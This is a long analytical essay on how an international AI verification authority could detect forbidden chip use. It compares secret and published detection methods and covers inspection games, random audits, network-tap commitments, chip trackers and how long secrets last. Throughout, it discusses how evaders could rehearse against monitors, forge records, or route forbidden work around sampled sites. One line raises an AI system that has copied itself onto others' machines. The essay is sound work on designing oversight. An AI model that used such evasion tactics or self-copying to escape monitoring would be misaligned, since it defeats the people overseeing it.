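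American tax law has a more specific protection. Under Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the government to disclose its standards for selecting tax returns for audit, or the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" the assessment, collection or enforcement of taxes. Serious impairment is a more demanding test than a risk of circumvention. But the Secretary, who is in charge of the audits, decides whether the test is met, while under exemption 7(E) a judge decides whether the agency has explained itself well enough. A world authority that copied the tax rule would decide for itself whether its methods could stay secret, unless the agreement gave that decision to someone else.

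Police can also resist disclosure during a lawsuit. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, examines a doctrine under which American courts weigh the need for secrecy against the other side's need for the information. Federal judges have cited the doctrine in more than 1,100 opinions over forty years. The article argues that the doctrine gives police a dangerously boundless power, and that in practice they can claim secrecy only for methods they can use in the field without revealing them. By that standard, the authority could keep its electricity analysis secret for much longer than the design of a device it attaches to someone else's computers.

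These rules show that democracies accept some secrecy about detection, but not that the secrecy works. A judge applying exemption 7(E) asks whether disclosing a technique might help a lawbreaker, but doesn't have to ask whether the technique catches anyone.

### Rehearsal on a replica

A state that must not get caught has little room for trial and error, because if its first attempt to deceive a network tap fails, the authority learns that it is cheating. In Swire's terms this is a first attack, the kind against which secrecy is most useful. Rehearsing on a copy of the tap makes secrecy much less useful, because the state has in effect attacked the tap thousands of times before it tries to deceive the real one.

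Swire and Aitel had an early version of this dispute. Aitel objected to the example of the program with eleven traps because a hacker can run any program as many times as the attack requires. Swire replied, in a passage quoted in Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that some software runs on somebody else's system, where the attacker has no continuous access. Both had a point, and which point applies to an AI authority's detector depends on where the detector runs. An evader can take apart a device in its own data centre. It can't practise against analysis software on the authority's computers unless someone publishes or steals the program, and even then it would lack the other data that the authority feeds in. Swire makes a similar point about large air-defence systems, where an attacker may be able to test the parts but can't simulate the whole response in advance.

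*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that evaders will rehearse and assumes that the inspected party is a state with the best cyberattack skills in the world. It proposes combining open testing with several layers of defence. Before any state relies on the system, outside experts would attack it and the designers would fix the flaws this exposes, so an evader would need an attack that all of them missed. The most important parts would also be very simple, which leaves fewer places for a flaw to go unnoticed.

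The evader would then have to defeat every layer at once, each time it cheats. If it switched off a tap, the authority would notice that the tap had stopped sending fingerprints of the traffic. The evader would instead have to make the tap produce false records that still look right when someone later checks a random sample. The paper uses the cryptographic idea of a "covert adversary", who cheats only if the expected gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught. Such an adversary has to avoid being caught even once, whereas an open enemy can fail many times and keep trying.

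Rehearsal could greatly improve an evader's chances. Suppose a forbidden training run requires deceiving the monitors 50 times, and each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm. The chance of getting through all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. If rehearsal reduces the risk on each attempt to one in a thousand, the chance of success rises to about 95 per cent. If the monitors then add a layer that the evader could not rehearse against, and it independently catches one attempt in ten, the chance falls back to about half of one per cent.

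Probably the best argument for keeping some methods secret is that even a mediocre detector is valuable if the evader can't practise against it. The authority could still publish how the taps and chip circuits work and invite people to attack them, while keeping one or two other methods secret. Guards and unannounced visits might provide similar protection without secret technology, since a laboratory can practise against a copy of a device more easily than it can rehearse for a suspicious inspector.

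It is uncertain whether open testers would find most attacks before a hostile state did. The working paper reports no experiment on this, and its author calls the section on threats underdeveloped and asks security experts to improve it. The testers must find nearly every serious flaw, while the state needs only one workable route through all the layers. A state can also spend more than a university and read everything the testers publish. But secrecy wouldn't remove the problem, because such a state can take apart the devices in its own data centres.

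Alarms from a secret layer are also harder to resolve. The working paper points out that a failed check doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a software error or something else, such as a cosmic ray that flipped one digit in a memory chip. If cheats can blame every alarm on a malfunction, they have less to fear, but if the authority treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will collapse. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. It recommends that both sides test the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agree on how much more the inspected party must disclose as suspicion grows. They can't do either for a detector that only one of them knows about. The authority could still use a secret method to decide where to send inspectors, but it would need other evidence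 that it was willing to show before it accused anyone.

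## The case for publishing the method and hiding only the random draw

An auditor can tell a company exactly how an audit works and still surprise it, as long as the company doesn't know which invoices the auditor will ask for. An AI authority could likewise publish how its instruments work, how it analyses what they record, and what share of sites or records it checks. It would keep secret only which ones it will check, and only until it is too late for anyone to alter them.

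The random draw then serves as the secret key, and anyone can calculate an evader's chance of guessing it. If inspectors randomly choose 10 of 1,000 sites to visit, each site has a 1 per cent chance of a visit, whether or not its owner has read the inspectors' manual.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem, called an inspection game, since the early 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side may tamper with the items to make detection less likely, so Dresher treated sampling as a game between two opponents.

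*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives formulas for Dresher's game and several extensions of it. A small case shows why an inspector can safely publish the odds. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in three months and a state wants to violate an agreement once. The state gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught, and it can see whether the inspector has already come. The inspector's best plan is to visit with probability 1/4 in the first month, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The last month needs more protection because a state that waits may see the inspector use up the visit early, and can then cheat safely.

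With these odds, the state gains 1/2 on average whichever month it plans for. Reading the inspector's plan doesn't help the state, because no month is better than another. With any other odds, the state could gain more by planning for certain months, and the inspector would have to hope it never found out which.

The state still gains something, because everyone knows when the inspector has used the only visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. If every month has the same independent chance of a visit, a visit in January doesn't make February any safer for a cheat. The authority would need some spare inspectors, because the random draw will sometimes produce more visits than usual.

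An inspector can even gain by announcing the odds of a visit, if the state being inspected believes the announcement. Without an announcement, if the state always behaved, the inspector would prefer to save the visit for later, but if the state expected that, it would cheat now. So in the mathematical solution, the state cheats some of the time. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector can prevent this by committing to the odds in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and think it applies naturally to inspections.

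Von Stengel's formulas show how much an inspector can gain from leadership. Suppose there is one visit in two months, the stakes for the state are the same as before, and a detected violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/3. Without a binding announcement, the state cheats in the first month with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average loss is 2/3 of an undetected violation. If the inspector publicly commits to the same odds, the state complies as long as a visit is still possible, and the average loss falls to 1/3. The state expects the same gain in both cases, so the inspector's improvement comes only from being unable to go back on the plan.

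In practice, inspections are often more predictable than a random draw. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, looks at ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger who thinks only about money will pay if the chance of an inspection, multiplied by the fine, is at least the fare. Munich inspected at about this rate, and in the model the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before being checked. They could do this just by knowing where the next inspection was, without any secret knowledge of how inspections worked.

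### How much checking is enough

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced the covert adversary, the opponent from the previous section who weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of detection. They had in mind companies and governments for which the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging. If such an evader would gain 10 from a violation and lose 40 if the authority detected it, the probability of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent, to deter the violation.

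A workload here is one job that the chips perform, and each leaves one record. Suppose the authority checks a share *s* of all records, chosen at random, and checking a forbidden workload's record always exposes it. The probability of detecting at least one of *k* forbidden workloads is then 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, the same formula as for finding sabotaged chips in a sample. If the authority checks 1 per cent of records, the results are as follows.

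| Forbidden workloads | Probability of detection | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 28 | 24.5% | Yes |
| 29 | 25.3% | No |
| 100 | 63.4% | No |
| 300 | 95.1% | No |

The authority therefore deters only evaders who need 29 or more forbidden workloads. If 28 would be enough to do serious harm, the authority has to check more. Checking 2 per cent would deter anyone who needs 15 or more.

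These figures assume that the evader keeps the gain even after detection. If the evader loses it, as in Avenhaus's model, the required probability falls to 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent, which the authority would reach at 23 workloads. Aumann and Lindell similarly say that robbing a bank is more tempting if a robber who is caught can keep the money. An authority could order a state to delete a forbidden model, but it couldn't make the engineers forget what they had learned, and it might never find every copy, so it seems safer to plan for the higher figure.

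No amount of checking deters a violation if the gain is larger than the loss. A government that expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage might value the gain at 100, so a loss of 40 wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The authority would need either heavier penalties or a way to stop the training run before it finished. It is also unclear what an AI system could lose if it had copied itself onto other people's machines.

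The calculation also depends on the evader not knowing the draw. If it knows which 1 per cent of records the authority will check, it can put its forbidden workloads in the other 99 per cent. The probability of detection is then zero, whether the evader hides 28 workloads or 3 million, and it would still be zero if the authority checked half of all records. A weak random number generator, a clerk who sells the list or an inspector who always starts with the newest files could therefore ruin an otherwise good inspection scheme.

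The number of random checks needed to detect a given *share* of forbidden workloads hardly depends on how many workloads there are, so sampling requires relatively little checking even at large scale. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calculates that if 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of the records are faulty. In its example of 200,000 AI chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day, about 11,000 clean checks a day would show, with the same confidence, that at most 0.028 per cent of the requests were forbidden.

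But 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests. The verifier would check only about one request in 1.6 million, so it would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 forbidden requests, compared with 95 per cent if the authority checked one record in a hundred. Sampling at this rate could expose a data centre that used a noticeable part of its capacity for forbidden work, but it would almost certainly miss one person who asked a model for help with a weapon.

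### Commit first, challenge later

A data-centre operator has to commit to its records before the draw because it could rewrite a computer file in a second, whereas inspectors can arrive at a building before anyone has time to empty it.

Cryptographers have an old technique of this kind called cut-and-choose. In the version that Aumann and Lindell use, one party prepares several copies of an encrypted calculation and sends them all. The other picks one at random to use and demands to see inside the rest. With ten copies, a sender who tampered with one has a 90 per cent chance of having to reveal it.

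The working paper applies the same order of events to a data centre:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and computes a fingerprint of each batch, without interpreting what is in it.
2. The tap sends the fingerprints along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones. The operator computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
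3. The operator keeps the readable records and writes a list of what they contain. One entry might say that a certain series of fingerprints belongs to a chatbot's answer to one request.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the records behind them.
5. The records go into a sealed environment inside the data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks that the records match the fingerprints, runs the computation again, and tests whether the rules allowed it, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
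6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, they release a very short result to both sides.

Both sides can know every step of this procedure in advance. The tap doesn't attach the time to its fingerprints, because a compromised tap could hide stolen data in the last digits of a timestamp. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when the fingerprints arrive.

An operator fails the challenge outright if it can't produce a record or if the record doesn't match its fingerprint. If rerunning the computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the workload, or there may be a technical problem, so someone has to investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, they release no verdict, and this also leads to an investigation.

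The verifier can challenge a record for as long as the operator has to store it, which partly answers the worry about rehearsal. An evader can practise against today's published analysis software until its forbidden workload passes. But the fingerprints stop it from changing the record afterwards, and next year the authority may examine the same record with better software that didn't exist when the evader practised. Late detection is less useful for preventing harm, but the prospect of it may still deter a government that expects to stay in power for some time.

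### A draw that outsiders can check

If the authority makes the draw itself, governments might suspect it of picking its rivals too often and sparing its friends. It can address this suspicion by using public randomness, which is a random number that everyone can see and no one could have predicted or chosen.

Suppose every data centre hands over its fingerprints by Monday evening and a public lottery produces a number on Tuesday. Under a published rule, the authority attaches the lottery number to each fingerprint, puts the result through the hash function again, and checks the record if the new fingerprint, read as a number, is divisible by 100. This selects about 1 per cent of the records. Anyone with Monday's fingerprints and Tuesday's number can reproduce the list, so the authority can't quietly add a rival's record or leave out a friend's. Outsiders don't need to see the records to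 do this, though they might be able to infer how busy a data centre was from the number of fingerprints.

The order also matters, because if the lottery took place on Sunday, an operator could work out which records the rule would select and change them before Monday evening.

Governments that don't trust anyone else's lottery can generate the random number together. Aumann and Lindell mention coin-tossing as one of the simplest tasks that mutually distrustful parties can perform securely. Each government picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, the governments reveal their numbers and add them up, keeping only, say, the last hundred digits. The total is random if at least one government picked its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal. A government that disliked the total could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement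 would need a penalty for refusing.

A visit to a building is harder to arrange, because a public lottery would warn the owner. The authority could publish a commitment to a secret number for each week of the coming year. At the start of each week, it would combine that week's secret number with a new public one to select the sites. Only the authority could work out the list beforehand, but after the visits it would reveal the week's secret number so that anyone could check that it had visited the selected sites. The secret number is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since a staff member who leaked it would spoil one week of inspections but leave the method intact.

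Public randomness also helps people believe the announced odds. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is working properly or is permanently short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes the firm more inclined to think the inspector is short of capacity. After enough of these periods in a row, the firm starts to violate the rules, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

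This can happen quickly. Suppose a working inspectorate has a 30 per cent chance of visiting each site in a given month, and an overstretched one has a 5 per cent chance. A company that initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectorate is overstretched will put the chance of a visit that month at 27.5 per cent. Each month without a visit multiplies the odds that the inspectorate is overstretched by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After a year without visits, the company puts the chance that it is overstretched at about 81 per cent, and the chance of a visit in the next month at only about 10 per cent. If it takes a 25 per cent chance to deter the company, it is no longer deterred, even if the inspectorate is working and missed it only by chance.

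In Lukyanov's model, an audit that finds nothing improves the inspector's reputation, so it makes sense for the authority to publish a record of all its inspections, not just the violations it finds. If it also publishes each week's draw afterwards, a company that wasn't inspected can see that its site was not drawn and that inspectors visited every site that was. An authority that was short of staff could not hide the shortage for long, so it should announce only inspection odds that it has enough staff to meet.

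### Missing records and innocent faults

Random checks can't detect forbidden work at a data centre that the authority doesn't know about. A hidden site has no tap and hands over no fingerprints, so the authority would miss the work even if it checked every record it received. Dresher's warning about tampering applies here, since the simplest way to tamper with a sample is to keep some items off the list. The authority could make its list more complete by tracking chips from the factory onward.

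Innocent faults can cause false alarms even at sites the authority knows about. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check because of a software error or a damaged file, the formula used for detecting cheats gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. An authority that checks enough records to catch a careful evader will therefore keep finding faults at honest data centres.

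False alarms also make honesty less attractive, an effect Avenhaus includes in his model of a state and an inspectorate. Without false alarms, if a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught, the probability of detection must exceed 20 per cent to make cheating worse than honesty. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and losing 30, it can expect to lose 3 by behaving well, and the probability of detection must exceed 26 per cent.

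An inspectorate can usually reduce false alarms only by making its test less sensitive, so that it misses more violations. In Avenhaus's model, it does best by announcing the setting with the fewest false alarms at which cheating is no better for the state than complying, and the state then complies. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also assume that the inspector discloses its procedures to the other side, and conclude that the other side complies under reasonable assumptions.

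These results favour publishing alarm settings, though by Swire's reasoning they should be kept secret, like a map of a minefield. But the state in Avenhaus's model can choose only whether to cheat, while a real evader can also choose how much. If the authority announced that it would overlook one failed check in a thousand as an innocent fault, a data centre with very reliable equipment could use that allowance for forbidden work. The authority would do better to investigate every failed check, or a random share of them, and not promise to ignore any. This would cost more, and honest operators would face more questions.

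### When there are too few inspectors

Keeping the draw secret can also be a mistake. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compared deterring speeding with setting school exams, and found that announcing where enforcement will fall sometimes achieves more than leaving people to guess. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), sets out a model with *Z* miles of road and *G* police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if an officer is there.

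If the officers' positions are random and secret, the expected fine on each mile is *KG*/*Z*. Suppose there are 100 miles of road and 10 officers, speeding is worth $10 a mile, and the fine is $50. The expected fine is $5 a mile, so drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the police announce where the officers are, drivers slow down on those 10 miles, because a certain fine of $50 outweighs a gain of $10. They still speed on the other 90, but that is better than speeding everywhere.

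With 30 officers, the expected fine is $15, and secrecy makes drivers obey the limit on all 100 miles, while an announcement would make them obey it on only 30. Secrecy begins to deter more speeding than an announcement at *G* = *VZ*/*K*, which is 20 officers in this example.

As a middle option, police with only 10 officers could announce that all of them will be somewhere on a particular 49-mile stretch and keep their exact positions secret. The expected fine there is $500/49, or about $10.20, so drivers obey the limit on 49 miles instead of 10. Lazear reports that the California Highway Patrol used this kind of strategy on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Police can also concentrate their efforts in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that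 occasional periods of intense policing, started at random, can be part of the best way to reduce crime.

An authority with few inspectors could copy the approach used on the 49-mile stretch by announcing that this year it will sample only from the largest data centres, and will check enough of their records to make cheating there not worth the risk. The draw within that group would stay secret, so the authority would still be publishing its method and hiding the draw.

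Lazear's result is less encouraging for an AI authority than for the police, though. Drivers in his model don't speed more on one road because the police are watching another, and every mile they drive more slowly makes people safer. An evader that learns the authority is watching the largest data centres can move its forbidden training run to smaller ones, and one successful run may do all the harm the agreement was meant to prevent. Announcing where the authority will check is therefore most useful if evaders have nowhere else to go. That might be the case if only a few dozen data centres in the world could carry out a forbidden training run, but not under a limit of sixteen H100s, which an evader could exceed in an ordinary office.

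## Whether secret methods stay secret

The harm from publishing a detection method depends on whether evaders would have learned it anyway, and how soon. If a government would have found out in two years how the authority spots hidden chips, publication gives that government a two-year head start. The authority may lose the use of the method altogether if the government would never have found out.

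A secret method can get out if someone who knows it talks, an evader takes apart a device that contains it, or evaders work it out from which of them the authority catches. Few methods face all three risks equally, so some will probably stay secret much longer than others.

### Trackers in chip shipments

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. The story, which The Citizen also ran as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. The shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

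The Commerce Department's export-control bureau usually took part in the tracking, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes did. Agents could ask a company that was not under suspicion for its consent, or install the tracker without telling it. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025).

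Smugglers already knew to look for trackers. Two China-based resellers of restricted chips told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them. Earlier that month, US prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars, and an affidavit in the case quotes a message telling one of them to check some servers for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully." The general idea was much older. Customs agents put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport in 1985, according to a court decision.

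The Reuters story therefore probably taught experienced smugglers little, though it may have warned beginners. Even a smuggler who knows about trackers has to find them. Suppose agents hide trackers in five of a smuggler's 50 shipments, and a careful search finds a tracker 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the agents have a 67 per cent chance of following at least one shipment to its destination. Trackers resemble random inspections in that the choice of shipments can stay secret even after everyone knows the method.

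Smuggling has continued. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that someone had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the Commerce Department looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and checks on foreign buyers. He doesn't mention hidden trackers, perhaps because agents use them to build a case against someone they already suspect.

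None of this shows whether the trackers became less useful after August 2025. That would require knowing how many tracked shipments led agents to a smuggler before and after the story. Reuters could not even find out how often agents used trackers, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment.

### A cipher in millions of radios

An authority that attached a secret device to every AI chip would be in much the same position as the designers of TETRA, a police radio system that some railways, pipelines and power companies also use. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed TETRA in the 1990s and published most of the standard, but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers could see the ciphers only after signing a confidentiality agreement, and had to make their radios hard to reverse-engineer.

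Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), of the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, report in *All cops are broadcasting* that they nevertheless recovered three of the four ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. One of the ciphers, TEA1, supposedly used a key of 80 binary digits, but its designers had included a step that cut the key to 32. The researchers could find the shortened key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. Trying every 80-digit key at that speed would take around 500 million years.

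TEA1 was the cipher for commercial users, but some police forces and militaries outside Europe also relied on it. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that TEA1 would not have been exportable with a full-strength key. He also said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the ciphers' designers had included government employees. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the shortened key and could have told their customers how to protect themselves.

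So the manufacturers and, presumably, some governments knew about the weakness, but the public and many of the people who relied on the radios didn't. Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably had the specification too. Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks, and Zetter replied that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce one. If a hostile state got the specification early on, the later years of secrecy protected nobody from that state and kept its potential victims from switching to something better.

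ETSI at first planned to keep even its replacement ciphers secret. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this. After heavy criticism, ETSI's members voted in October 2023 to publish all seven ciphers, old and new. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* quotes ETSI as saying that secrecy was common practice in the early 1990s, and that scrutiny of public ciphers lets people fix faults before the ciphers are widely used.

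Murgatroyd had also advised users who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption as a second layer. In 2025 Midnight Blue disclosed six more flaws in TETRA, again found by reverse engineering. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that some of them undermined end-to-end encryption used by intelligence agencies and special forces. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* reports that at least one end-to-end encryption product ETSI had endorsed had a weakness similar to TEA1's.

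Meijer and colleagues conclude that keeping a cipher secret while distributing it in millions of devices is "a strategy that eventually collapses." TETRA's secrecy lasted more than twenty years before it collapsed publicly, and an AI chip will probably be obsolete long before it is that old. But an authority shouldn't expect its methods to stay secret for that long. Few outsiders studied TETRA's security, perhaps because the secrecy put them off, whereas every state with a large data centre would have a reason to open the authority's device as soon as it arrived. Reverse engineering will probably also get faster as AI models improve at reading machine code.

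### How many people can keep a secret

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how long people can keep a secret. If *n* people know it and each has the same independent chance *p* of disclosing it in any year, the chance that none of them discloses it within *t* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

*p* is hard to estimate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. The NSA had about 30,000 staff and PRISM lasted about six years, which makes 180,000 person-years. A chance of about four in a million per person per year gives roughly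 even odds of a disclosure in that time.

Tuskegee gave almost the same figure, but the FBI case gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to an inspectorate with 7,000 staff, including the case where only 50 of them know the method. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives 7,000 as the size of the World Health Organization.

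| People who know | Yearly chance of disclosure per person | Still secret after 1 year | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 4.09 in a million | 97% | 75% | 49% |
| 7,000 | 245 in a million | 18% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 50 | 4.09 in a million | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 245 in a million | 99% | 88% | 74% |

For the full staff, the secret has an even chance of getting out within about 24 years on the lower estimate and within five months on the higher one. An authority can't plan much with a range that wide.

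In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) noticed that Grimes's equations were wrong for groups that shrink over time, because they implied that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size, the only kind in the table, still stand. Another reader objected that nobody could get a general value of *p* from three cases when the value from one was over 50 times the others. The handling editor answered that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest.

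In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) points out that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which makes *p* too high. But Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole staffs, when most employees probably knew nothing, and this makes *p* too low. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a yearly *p* of about 123 in a million for each of them. Counting only the 28 FBI agents directly involved in hair analysis gives about 0.4 per cent, and at that rate a secret shared by 50 people would have only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The very reassuring third row of the table is the least trustworthy because it combines an estimate based on a whole staff with a count of insiders.

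People might also leak detection methods for different reasons. All three scandals came out because somebody thought the public ought to know about wrongdoing. An inspector has less reason of that kind to reveal how the authority finds chips, but an evader might pay a great deal for the information. An inspector who sold it would try to keep the sale secret.

Something like this seems to have happened to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In May 2025, it told its member states that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back several years. The documents may not have described detection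 methods, but an AI authority would have to protect its methods from the same kind of opponent.

Even Swire, whose model favours secrecy for surveillance, thinks secrets now come out sooner. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, he argues that the internet makes leaks easy to spread and that agencies depend on technical staff who often dislike secrecy. Some contractors listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn when looking for work. After the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, none of the many people Swire spoke to in American intelligence called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a big Silicon Valley company told Swire that more than 90 per cent of its employees would. An AI authority would have to hire many of its experts from the same industry.

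### Learning from other people's arrests

Evaders can also learn from the authority's successes. Feldgoise notes that US indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten chip-smuggling schemes. A smuggler who reads about them can see which routes and false labels failed.

Suppose a hidden method catches 30 per cent of shipments through one port and none through another, and nothing else stops them. A smuggler who sends ten shipments through each port has a 97 per cent chance of losing at least one at the first and will lose none at the second. That might be enough to make the smuggler switch to the second port without learning what the method was. A government planning a single forbidden training run would have far fewer results to learn from, which is one of Swire's conditions for secrecy to work.

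Some detection methods depend on traces that anyone can study. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Kondi works for C4ADS, a research group with no power to search anyone. If an outsider can find the routes this way, smugglers can use the same records to see what trail they leave. Satellites can also be studied from outside, and Just Security notes that amateur astronomers have tracked spy satellites. An evader who knows when the authority's satellites pass overhead can keep delivery trucks indoors at those times.

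### Secrets that lasted

Some methods have stayed secret from their targets for decades. American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to governments. Meijer and colleagues cite the case as a warning about closed designs, since weak ciphers survived in such equipment for decades. It is also encouraging for an authority that wants to keep secrets, because the secret lasted even though customers had the machines in their own offices.

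Cold War eavesdropping methods also stayed secret for a long time. Swire explains that much of the eavesdropping was passive, done from listening posts around the edges of the Soviet Union, so the targets had no sign of it. Telephone monopolies with long-standing ties to the government helped with much of the rest. But he adds that when Soviet spies did steal secrets, they gave them to the Soviet Union, not the public. A method can therefore look to historians as if it stayed secret for 25 years even though its targets knew about it.

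There may be many more lasting secrets, but as Hagen observes, one that is still secret can't appear in anyone's list of examples, so the known cases make secrecy look less durable than it is. The authority's methods most likely to stay secret would be those that resemble the listening posts. Examples include satellite analysis and a comparison of electricity records that a few dozen people run on computers evaders can't access.

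Hagen also notes that many secret plans need only temporary secrecy to work. A tracker that works for one year can still catch everyone who smuggles chips that year, and those arrests may break up groups that would have operated for much longer. Temporary secrecy helps the authority most against evaders who are in a hurry, because a government that can wait will let others go first and learn from what happens to them.

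### How the authority could find out

Customs, police and intelligence agencies probably already have much of the evidence needed to settle the question. For each method they have retired, they could report when they started using it, how many people knew about it, when targets first took precautions and when the public found out. If targets usually adapted years before the public knew, publication would have done little harm. Messages on seized phones can show when targets first adapted, as in the affidavit about trackers. Comparing detection rates before and after a disclosure would show how much the disclosure mattered.

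The authority could also run its own trials. It could give one team of testers the full description of a detector, and give another only what a real evader would have, such as the device itself and the public record of who was caught. Both teams would try to cheat. If the second team did as well as the first after three months, publishing the description would save a real evader about three months. If the second team was still failing after two years, the authority would have a good reason to keep the description secret.

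Testers who fail can't rule out a leak. The authority could check for one by giving each of its offices a slightly different false figure for the electrical load that triggers an inspection. If several sites then kept their load just below one office's figure, the authority would know that the figure had leaked and which office to investigate first.

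## Whether evaders profit from what is published

A published or leaked method helps an evader only if the evader can act on it. A job applicant who is five feet one gains nothing from learning that an employer's software ranks tall people higher for shelf-stacking jobs. The example comes from *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, in which the law professors Cofone and Strandburg ask when knowing about an algorithm lets people get a decision they don't deserve.

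### What an evader has to be able to change

Such algorithms rely on proxies, which are things people can measure in place of things they can't. A bank doesn't know whether a customer will repay a loan, so it looks at income. An AI authority can't see through a warehouse wall, so it looks at the electricity meter. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold together:

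1. The proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something the person can change.
3. The change is worth its cost, counting everything the person has to change at the same time.
4. The change improves the measurement without improving the conduct behind it.

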